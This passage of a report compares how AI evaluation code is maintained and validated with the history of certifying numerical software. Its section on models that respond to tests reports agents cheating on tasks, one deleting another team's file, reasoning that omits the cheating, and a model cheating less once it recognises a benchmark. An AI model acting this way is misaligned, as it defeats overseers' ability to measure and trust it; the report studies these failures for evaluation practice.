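Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness. It has since grown to more than 120 implementations covering over 200 tasks, according to its *About the Register*. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, maintains it under a contract with the institute.

Abbas and colleagues report that in the early months, the maintainers preferred evaluations that other researchers cited, that came from a major laboratory or academic group, and on which leading models still scored low. The maintainers also looked for published results to compare with. Volunteers wrote many of the implementations, working for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Each volunteer first wrote a plan that included the scoring method, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan.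 Volunteers then worked in pairs, checking each other's code on part of the data.

Any custom scorer needed unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. The maintainers took this rule from *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, in which Black, Arbeid and colleagues set minimum requirements for the institute's own evaluations. Reviewers also read run logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, because a broken tool could make a model look weak.

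The requirements later became more demanding. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* requires a report on whether the evaluation's name accurately describes what it measures, and an analysis of each tested model's transcripts, or of a random 100 of them. AI agents can prepare most of this material, but a human maintainer reads the code before accepting it.

Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends testing the scoring with a "gold solver", a program that submits the right answers. DA-Code's scorer passed this check only after eleven fixes. To check an LLM judge that compares systems, the guide suggests starting with 50 to 100 verdicts from people or a stronger judge. That is enough to find a bad judge but not to measure a good one precisely. If a judge agrees with 45 of 50 human verdicts, its true agreement rate could easily be eight percentage points above or below 90%. The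 guide therefore says to collect more verdicts if the uncertainty is too large.

Cost limited how much of an evaluation anyone ran. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that testing only a random sample, capped at $100 or 10% to 20% of the questions, can miss rare but important cases. For example, if a scorer mishandles five of 500 questions, a random 10% sample misses all five about 59% of the time, and a 20% sample misses them about 33% of the time. The maintainers also had to repeat their manual tests whenever an implementation changed.

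Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations and papers that leave out details among the obstacles they met. A volunteer who matched the original score could therefore have copied a bug from the reference implementation.

### From reviewed code to a register

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one fixed version of it. The maintainers had found that evaluations in a single package needed conflicting versions of other software. They also concluded that full quality checks for every submission created "unreasonable amounts of friction" and could not keep up with the number of evaluations.

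Inspect Evals now reviews submissions to the register in two stages. Programs first check that the file has the right format, that the repository is public and that the stated version exists. For a new entry or a significant change, Claude then checks that each task has a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches the code, and that the code does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. Authors can appeal against Claude's objections, and maintainers can override them.

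None of these checks establishes that the scorer's verdicts are right. Evaluations no longer have to meet the old quality guidelines to be included. The maintainers plan to show how well each evaluation follows the guidelines and let users decide how much that matters.

The register solves the software problem. Users install each evaluation separately, so an update to one can't break another, and they get the exact version its author vouched for. But new evaluations no longer get the paired check or the maintainer's review, so users rely on the author's word instead. Anyone who wants independent validation has to do it themselves or pay someone else to do it.

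Some users were already doing this under the old system. In September 2025, eight staff members at the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback. The problems Arcadia collected from users included crashes, badly configured tools and silent failures. Users didn't trust the implementations, so they ran their own checks and duplicated one another's work.

### Who pays for the maintenance

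Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, a grant application from autumn 2025, gives the budget for one three-month period. The UK institute's contract was worth £53,000. Arcadia had asked for enough to raise its capacity from 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but the contract covered only 1.2 staff. Several grant-makers on the funding site Manifund supplied the further $50,000 Arcadia sought, which would bring the total to about £90,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, said that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had paid for coordinating the volunteers.

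The library had about 90 evaluations at the time, so £90,000 a quarter comes to about £4,000 per evaluation per year. EISPACK's first release cost $15,500 per routine, or nearly $120,000 in today's money. The comparison is rough because EISPACK's figure covers writing and testing a routine once, while Arcadia's covers a year of upkeep, additions and management. Still, £4,000 would not buy many days of an engineer's time, and an agent evaluation has more parts that can break than an eigenvalue routine.

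In 2026 the UK institute also released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems that surround an evaluation. AISI, as the institute is known, divides these into five layers:

- Evaluate, the framework for writing and scoring tests;
- Isolate, which contains untrusted code;
- Connect, which manages and audits calls to model providers;
- Run, the researcher's machine, data and computing;
- Scale, which hosts the largest downloadable models.

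The Playbook should save other organisations from building all this themselves. The institute showed it to its foreign counterparts in Seoul, at the meeting described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But it is a guide to building and running evaluations and doesn't provide reviewers for particular scorers.

Correct scorers matter more as more organisations share the same code. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR, another independent evaluator, built its platform on Inspect. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a hacking test, on the public version in Inspect Evals, according to a staff member at the UK institute. A fault in that code could affect two governments' tests. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn that a widely used repository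 can spread its errors through the field.

### Harbor's parity experiments

Harbor checks more systematically whether a new implementation matches the original. An adapter converts each task of an existing benchmark into four parts: an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. Any agent connected to Harbor can then attempt the task. By May 2026 Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. Connecting each agent to each benchmark would take $22 \times 80 = 1{,}760$ pieces of code, but the common format needs $22 + 80 = 102$.

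The team runs a parity experiment to show that an adapted benchmark is faithful to the original. They run the same agent and model, with the same settings, several times on both versions, and report the average and standard error for each. A bot, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer also check every adapter. These reviewers and the contributors left more than 10,000 comments, roughly 125 per benchmark. Shi and colleagues credit about 80 people with contributing adapters.

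A parity experiment can't reveal much about tasks that the agent never solves. An agent that scores zero on a task in the original benchmark will also score zero on an adapted version that is impossible to complete. This could explain how the GAIA2 adapter, which never triggered the events its scorer was waiting for, passed Harbor's review. The team found the fault later, when people examined the hardest tasks individually. Using a stronger agent would help, and so would running the reference solution through both versions.

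Matching the original also preserves its mistakes. EISPACK's developers corrected errors while they translated the handbook's programs, but they were replacing the old code. Harbor's users want scores they can compare with published ones.

Shi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in a separate audit. They began with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of their attempts. An AI auditor reduced these to 307, fewer than 5% of the original tasks, which 14 people with experience in the relevant fields then reviewed. After further selection and repairs, 82 tasks became a new benchmark, Harbor-Index. About a third of the hardest candidates were broken, but this doesn't give a rate for the easier ones, since a broken task is more likely to look hard.

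This work is expensive. The evaluation behind the audit cost more than $300,000 in computing. One pass through the 82 tasks of Harbor-Index with GPT-5.5 cost $155 or $178, depending on the harness, so a $100 limit would not cover a single run.

### What a shared results format makes checkable

Every Eval Ever covers evaluation results rather than code. Each record describes one run in a common format, including who ran it, whether they also made the model, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, outputs and scores. Converters can produce these records from the logs of HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness.

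The format can reveal that two scores with the same name measure different things. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. If $L$ is the total prediction loss on the text, one program reports

$$e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}}$$

and another reports

$$e^{L/N_{\text{words}}}$$

For Llama-2-7B, the same loss gives 5.47 by the first formula and 8.79 by the second. For OPT-6.7B, the values are 10.86 and 12.29. Someone comparing Llama's 8.79 with a published 5.47 might conclude that compression had damaged the model, when only the denominator had changed.

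Batzner and colleagues developed the format with structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser feedback from about 110 more. Anyone can contribute records, community reviewers examine them, and core maintainers settle disputes. Nobody can edit an accepted record, so errors require a visible correction or retraction. If two harnesses give LLaMA-65B different MMLU scores, the database keeps both. Major contributors can become co-authors of a paper, an incentive that readers who certified ACM's algorithms mostly lacked.

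By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, and EvalEval, the group behind it, later reported around 229,000. Many records are incomplete. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature. An automatic check confirms that new records have the right structure, but a wrong score in the right format will pass.

### EleutherAI's harness

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness relies on ordinary open-source practice. Its contribution guide asks for automated style checks, unit tests, a licence agreement and a clear description of each proposed change. These rules are sensible for any software, but they don't require a second person to judge a set of answers and compare the verdicts with the scorer's.

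When contributors changed the harness's MMLU code in 2023, leaderboard users learned about it because Hugging Face had a reason to publish an explanation. A researcher who had used the old code privately would have had to come across that post to learn of the change.

### Which roles are filled

| Project | Contributors | Independent validation | Central office | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | Volunteers, then outside authors | Peers and maintainers until May 2026; now only checks for listing | Arcadia Impact | Paid staff for the older code; authors for registered code |
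| Harbor | About 80 people | Parity experiments and two human reviewers | Project team | Team plans to keep Harbor-Index updated |
| Every Eval Ever | Researchers, harness developers, leaderboards | Checks of format; community review | Core maintainers | Corrections and retractions |
| EleutherAI's harness | Open to anyone | Unit tests; users' own comparisons | EleutherAI | Users report faults and contributors fix them |

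EISPACK's team certified a version only after a site that had not helped adapt it had run the tests. None of the four AI projects requires such an outside test before release. Harbor's reviewers come closest to filling the validator's role, but they belong to the same project as the contributors.

Inspect Evals has the clearest arrangement for support. Arcadia Impact, which provides that support, aimed to respond to bug reports within three days and usually to fix the bug in that time. But in autumn 2025 it expected to have only about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to meet its targets for at least 80% of requests. EISPACK also promised support, with no budget for it, but hardly anyone reported a problem, whereas Arcadia was already receiving more requests than it could handle.

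### Can fast correction replace review?

The maintainers of Inspect Evals accept that only thorough checks can guarantee quality, but they would rather list an evaluation and tell users which checks it passed than require a full review first. This approach relies on somebody correcting faults quickly once users find them. One contributor said that reviews usually came within 24 hours, and another said that five of six changes were reviewed within three business days. Both were writing in support of Arcadia's grant application, so they are probably not typical.

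The history of numerical software gives this approach some support. ACM's refereed collection still contains three bad random number generators from the 1960s, while NAG improved its library with every release. But formal organisation doesn't guarantee that changes happen quickly. Demmel and colleagues proposed consistent handling of exceptional values in 2022, and four years later the reference BLAS still lacked it.

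But known faults in AI evaluations also stay unfixed for a long time. HAL's maintainers posted warnings 32 days after Liu reported three faults, and the archived numbers were still unchanged after 61 days. A volunteer had written a fix for τ²-bench's telecom re-grading, but the maintainers still hadn't merged it in November 2026. In both cases somebody had already found the cause, but recalculating scores or merging a fix depends on maintainers having time.

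The HAL team published its results in 2025 and Liu reported the faults in September 2026, so the wrong scores had been public for at least eight months before the maintainers heard about them. Fixing everything within three days of the report would have avoided only another two months of wrong scores. Running τ-bench's reference solutions through the Generalist scaffold before publication could have exposed the unscored attempts.

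## Where does the comparison with numerical software fail for safety evaluations?

Running a reference solution is useful only if people agree on the right answer. Many safety questions have no agreed answer, and even some numerical routines are hard to test this way. In 1977 Cowell and Fosdick divided mathematical software into two classes that need different kinds of testing.

"Precision-bound" software goes wrong mainly because computers round numbers. This class includes routines for eigenvalues, linear equations and special functions, so it covers both packages that NATS certified. Rounding is well understood, so Cowell and Fosdick considered the NATS tests adequate in principle.

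"Heuristic-bound" software includes routines for numerical integration, differential equations and nonlinear optimisation. These replace something continuous with a finite number of steps, which usually causes much larger errors than rounding does. For example, suppose a routine estimates the area under a curve $f$ from its values at $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The function

$$g(x) = c\,(x-x_1)^2 (x-x_2)^2 \cdots (x-x_n)^2$$

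is zero at every one of those points, but for positive $c$ there is a positive area under it. The routine sees the same values for $f$ and for $f+g$, so it returns the same answer for both. If $c$ is large, at least one answer is badly wrong. Choosing the points along the way doesn't help, because identical values lead to identical choices.

Therefore, no integration routine can be right for every function. Cowell and Fosdick wanted tests of such software to support careful statements about how much computation a reliable answer takes, at a stated level of confidence. For example, a test might show that a routine reached the requested accuracy on 95% of a family of functions, using 200 points on average.

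Scorers fall on the same scale. Exact-match scorers are at the precision-bound end, since each output has a right verdict and a mistake like the one on BBQ is an ordinary bug. Tests that run model-written code are in between. Each test has a definite result, but the tests only sample the program's behaviour, as an integration routine samples a curve, so faulty code can pass. LLM judges and people who grade with a written rubric are heuristic-bound.

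The comparison is weaker for safety evaluations because there may be no true answer to whether a model's reply is "safe", whereas an integral has a true value even when a routine computes it incorrectly.

### Judges that disagree about safety

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six LLM judges a model's replies to about 350 prompts. Some prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions such as whom to hire. Others concerned violence, crime or self-harm. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

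$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement and $D_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. These are the results in English:

| Question for the judge | Prompts | Raw agreement | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | Violence and crime | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is the reply safe? | Violence and crime | 92% | 0.60 |
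| Is the reply safe? | Advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

Agreement of 74% may be no better than chance if most verdicts are the same. Suppose one judge calls every reply unsafe and the other five call every reply safe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges then always agree, so agreement is 67%. But only a sixth of the verdicts are "unsafe", so shuffling them at random would produce 72% agreement. Similarly, on the advice prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly called them safe.

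A written rule on whether financial advice counts as unsafe could settle much of that disagreement, but it would not fix every problem. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash called one reply safe in English but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, although neither version had one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare with, so they could show inconsistency but not which judge was right.

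*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels on outputs from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. But people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the judges' accuracy on all outputs would be higher.

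Errors on the difficult outputs can still dominate a result. Some tests repeat an attack many times and count it as a success if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

After 10,000 attempts, the maximum for one method in the study, a false alarm is almost certain, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on nearly every request. One remedy is to have people check a sample of the flagged replies. If the reported success rate is 60% and only half of the flagged replies are harmful, the corrected rate is 30%. This correction doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed.

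Other studies found much better agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two LLM judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another, on a balanced sample of 80 items. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, though similar totals can hide many individual disagreements. The same study also compared GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 3,150 replies in ten languages. Both judges found the fewest unsafe replies in English and the most in Swahili, and the other eight languages fell in a similar order.

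The choice of judge matters more in *MultiBreak* (2026), where two recent judges gave jailbreak success rates that differed by about 30% for each of two models. The ranking of models may stay the same if a judge is equally strict with all of them, but it can change if the judge misreads one model's style.

The best reply to this objection is to treat a judge like an integration routine. Its developers can report how often it agrees with people on a stated kind of output, and check again when a new model or attack produces a different kind. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges and reports its results under several of them. Evaluators can also get more consistent verdicts by asking narrower questions, such as whether the model refused, but a refusal rate may be a poor measure of safety if the best response is a careful answer.

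The judge itself may also become unavailable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models from its tests partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. It also found that submitting harmful requests for judgment often led to account suspensions. A downloaded judge avoids both problems, but because it stays fixed, it may become less accurate as the models it scores change.

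### Models that respond to the test

An AI agent may behave differently in a test than in real use, while a matrix has the same entries whether it comes from a test program or a bridge designer. The agent may also find a way to pass the test without doing the task.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

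The gap between the extremes is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences are unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating can greatly inflate a capability score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited each run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The honest rate was therefore

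$$41.5\% \times (1 - 0.371) \approx 26.1\%$$

Kouremetis cites two earlier audits that found far lower rates of cheating, one in 0.3% of all logs and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. The second figure is more comparable to Kouremetis's 37.1%, which also counts only successful runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls its figures lower bounds, because the language model that searched the logs may have missed some cases. Asking the tested models could not replace this search, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

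AISI therefore has people read the logs before it publishes a capability result. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but reading the logs delays them. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A cheating rate depends partly on how clearly the rules define cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told that its ability to play chess was being tested. The model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the change is too large to dismiss. Clearer rules don't always prevent cheating. Kouremetis's strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet four models cheated more with an anti-cheating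 instruction than without one.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on isolated agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves in a large team.

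A harder problem is that a model may cheat less because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. If the effect is real, a low cheating score could mean that the model behaves well in general or only in tests it recognises, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

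Some of this can still be measured precisely. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one, without an LLM judge. This method can't count shortcuts that nobody planted, or show what the agent would do if it didn't recognise the test.

### How hard the evaluator tries

A model may have an ability that it doesn't show with a particular prompt or set of tools. Evaluators call the work of drawing it out elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. Even the user's choice of reasoning effort greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness.

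The number of attempts matters too. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4%. If every attempt had that chance independently, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed

$$1 - 0.986^{50} \approx 51\%$$

of the time. The true figure could be much lower if a few requests account for most of the successes and the rest almost never work. But a reader worried about a persistent attacker needs a result for many attempts, and a single-attempt score doesn't provide one.

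The results of numerical software that relies on heuristics also depend on the user's effort. Careful tuning improved the results of Excel's Solver, and testers could confirm this against NIST's certified answers. Evaluators have no certified value for how well a model can carry out a cyberattack at its best. A success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right set-up. A reference implementation with one fixed prompt could therefore give repeatable results that understate the danger.

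The Network offers a sensible way to limit this problem. Evaluators should always score outputs by the same rules, but may adapt the prompts and settings to each model when they want to know what it can do. They should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt to suit particular questions can get a score that doesn't carry over to new ones. Tuning on one set of questions and reporting results on another would reduce that risk.

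For a safety test, it would make sense to publish two scores. The first, from a fixed procedure, lets readers compare models. The second, reported with the number of attempts and hours of work behind it, gives a better idea of what a determined person could get the model to do. Even that score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the bound holds only if someone has ruled out cheating.

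### Public scorers and private tasks

NATS could describe its test matrices openly, since publishing a matrix doesn't improve a routine's performance on it. But a published AI task can end up in training data, and a model may then reproduce the answer from that data. Tasks about chemical or biological weapons may also contain information that evaluators should not publish.

Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data, but publishes its results, methods and a log of changes, and invites people to report errors. The Network also recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. This privacy can make faults harder to find, because people found many of the faults in AI evaluations, including HAL's unscored attempts, by examining public logs and code.

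A compromise is to publish the scorer and harness but keep the real tasks secret. The maintainers could release harmless practice tasks in the same format, with stored outputs and their agreed verdicts, so anyone could test the code. The owner could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private tasks, which would let an auditor confirm that nobody had changed them between two scoring runs.

This arrangement would miss faults in the tasks themselves, such as the wrong packet length in RedSage-Bench's reference answers. To find them, an independent reviewer would need access to the private set, enough expertise to judge the answers and, for hazardous subjects, permission to see them. Such reviewers would be fewer and more expensive than the readers who tested ACM's early algorithms.

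Publishing an LLM judge also lets developers adjust a model or an attack until the judge gives the verdict they want, perhaps without intending to exploit the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises this concern about attack methods that use a judge's feedback. Evaluators could keep a second judge private, or have people check a random sample of the verdicts. An exact-match scorer carries less of this risk because knowing the rule doesn't reveal the answer.

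### Which parts resemble a numerical routine?

A single evaluation can contain very different kinds of parts. In a typical hacking task, the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, and the scorer checks whether the submitted string matches. This check has a right answer that two programs should agree on, and so do building the prompts and calculating the percentage. Kouremetis's pass rate of 41.5% is this kind of result, and the methods that worked for linear algebra suit it well.

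The honest rate of 26.1% also depends on how cheating is defined and how reliably the auditor recognised it. The closer comparison here is with numerical integration. An evaluator can write down the definition, have people check a sample and report an error rate, but should not expect that error rate to hold for every future model.

Neither number measures how many tasks the models could have solved honestly with better tools or more attempts, or how they would act outside a test. Certifying the code can't establish either, because both depend on the model, the people using it and the effort they make.

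## Could a professional society certify safety evaluations, and what would the certificate say?

Professional societies have certified software before. In the 1990s NIST ran a testing service for POSIX, a standard for how programs use operating system services such as opening a file. Wakid and colleagues give 31 December 1997 as the testing service's end date. They list IEEE, a professional society for electrical and computer engineers, and the industry group X/Open as the bodies offering certificates. Two companies and X/Open did the testing, so IEEE could offer certificates without running a laboratory.

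### How NIST divided the work

For standards like POSIX, NIST worked with industry on test suites and made them public. A company could run the tests itself and declare that its product passed, or pay an accredited laboratory to run them.

Because the tests were public, developers could find faults in their products before anyone else examined them. Some makers of browsers for VRML, a format for three-dimensional scenes, ran NIST's suite throughout development. In April 1999 the United States, Canada, Germany, the UK and France also agreed to accept security evaluations from one another's accredited laboratories, so companies did not have to repeat them.

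NIST ended its validation services for POSIX, five programming languages and a graphics format between July 1997 and October 1998, and other organisations took over the certificates. NIST still validates cryptographic software. Accredited laboratories run known-answer tests on it, and the certificates normally expire after five years.

This arrangement had a written standard to test against, POSIX, and demand from users, both of which safety evaluations mostly lack. Wakid and colleagues stress that users must "promote and require" certification for the process to work. A certificate for a scorer would have little effect until regulators or customers asked for it.

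### The possible issuers

| Body | What it does now | Advantage | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Publishes refereed algorithms | Experienced code reviewers | Relies on volunteers |
| IEEE | Writes standards; certifies AI systems on ethical criteria | Already runs certification schemes | Those criteria don't cover scoring code |
| MLCommons | Runs shared AI benchmarks | Maintains reference implementations | AI companies are members |
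| NIST | Writes guidance and tests models | Government authority and measurement expertise | Priorities change with the government |
| International network of AI institutes | Publishes joint guidance | Ten members, several of which test models | Cannot license or certify anyone |
| ISO | Publishes international standards | Regulators worldwide recognise its standards | Leaves certification to others |
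| Accredited laboratories | Test products against other bodies' standards | Paid staff with proven competence | Need a specification; clients pay them |

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has the most relevant experience. Each of its MLPerf speed tests has a reference implementation, and competing companies examine one another's results before publication. Its AILuminate benchmark uses private prompts and several judge models to grade chatbots' replies to hazardous requests. Competitors have good reason to look for faults that help a rival, but much less reason to report a fault that improves everyone's results. Some members also make the models that MLCommons grades.

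ACM and IEEE don't sell models, although many of their members work for companies that do. Neither has a paid team to check safety scorers. The POSIX arrangement, in which a society issues the certificate and laboratories run the tests, looks like the best fit, as long as somebody pays the laboratories and writes the specification.

### What the official guidance leaves out

NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is the obvious starting point for a specification. NIST asked for comments on the initial public draft by 31 March 2026. A July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited that draft, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then.

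The Network's guide mostly covers capability tests, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes the building of new evaluations and agentic evaluations. The Network points to other documents on agents and says many of the guide's practices also apply to agentic evaluations. But a society that wanted to certify a test of refusals, cheating or deception would have to write most of the requirements itself.

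NIST has two newer projects, but neither fills this gap. NIST (2026) describes TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI systems. Organisations can adapt the framework to many uses, so it is a poor source of fixed requirements for a scorer. The other project, AITE, tests submitted models on data their makers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary, the first of four phases takes only a few outside models, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results.

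### Plans for outside evaluators

Governments have paid more attention to who should evaluate models than to the software the evaluators use. On 3 December 2026 the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and leaders of AI companies set deadlines under an existing accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

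Three bills, one of them still a discussion draft, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

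The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, shows how licensing might work. An organisation applying for a licence would have to submit a plan naming the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and explain how they would keep pace with the technology. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, it would get access to a developer's unredacted records and would have to report at least every six months. The government would revoke the licence if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete.

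These organisations would assess a developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk, so test scores would be only part of their evidence. But an applicant could list certified scorers in its plan, so that officials wouldn't have to examine the same code for every applicant.

Some states have similar plans. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits. In June, two California lawmakers proposed standards for outside assessors, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

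The EU's AI Act already provides for outside evaluation of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf (SpringLex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. An evaluator should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The Commission's AI Office says its views may still change.

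Britain has given BCS, its professional society for computing, a formal role in AI assurance. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under the previous government, counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, though independent assurance firms were a fairly small part of it. BCS leads the work on professionalisation in the consortium that followed, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS expects the first year to produce a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to professional certification.

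ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* identifies a shortage of technical standards as the main drawback of accrediting British assurance firms. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. This standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could meet it and still use a faulty scorer.

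### ACM's refusal to support licensing

ACM has already declined to support one form of certification, the licensing of software engineers. Texas began licensing them in 1998. ACM's council voted against licensing in 1999, and in 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint effort with the IEEE Computer Society to define what software engineers should know.

ACM opposed licensing software engineers mainly because the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could consistently produce reliable software. Its council thought the field was too immature to support that claim. ACM also objected that American engineering licences required exams in subjects that few software engineers used. A task force on safety-critical software, whose members included Knight and Leveson, also advised against licensing.

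A national licensing exam for software engineers opened in 2013, but only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and it closed in 2019. Few engineers evidently needed the licence, though the low turnout doesn't show whether licensing would have improved software.

The society would promise much less by certifying a scorer, because it would report only what one version of one program did on stated tests. But ACM's worry about how the public would read a licence still applies. A newspaper could easily report a "certified refusal scorer" as a "model certified as safe".

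### When volunteers misuse a society's name

A society can also be legally liable for what its volunteers do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, began selling a version with a time delay.

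A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to ASME about time delays. ASME's staff passed the question to the same chairman, who prepared the answer, and ASME sent it out on its own letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

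Hydrolevel sued, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, although the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for ASME, and the Court reasoned that the society was in the best position to stop people from abusing its reputation.

The same thing could happen with evaluation code. Suppose a reviewer who works for one AI company rules that a rival's harness breaks the specification because it retries failed requests. Even an honest ruling could cost the rival sales. A society should therefore publish each question with the name of whoever asked it, allow appeals, and require at least two people with no stake in the outcome to sign each interpretation. A 2004 US law limits the damages against standards bodies that notify the government of their activities,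 but it doesn't remove their liability.

### A draft certificate

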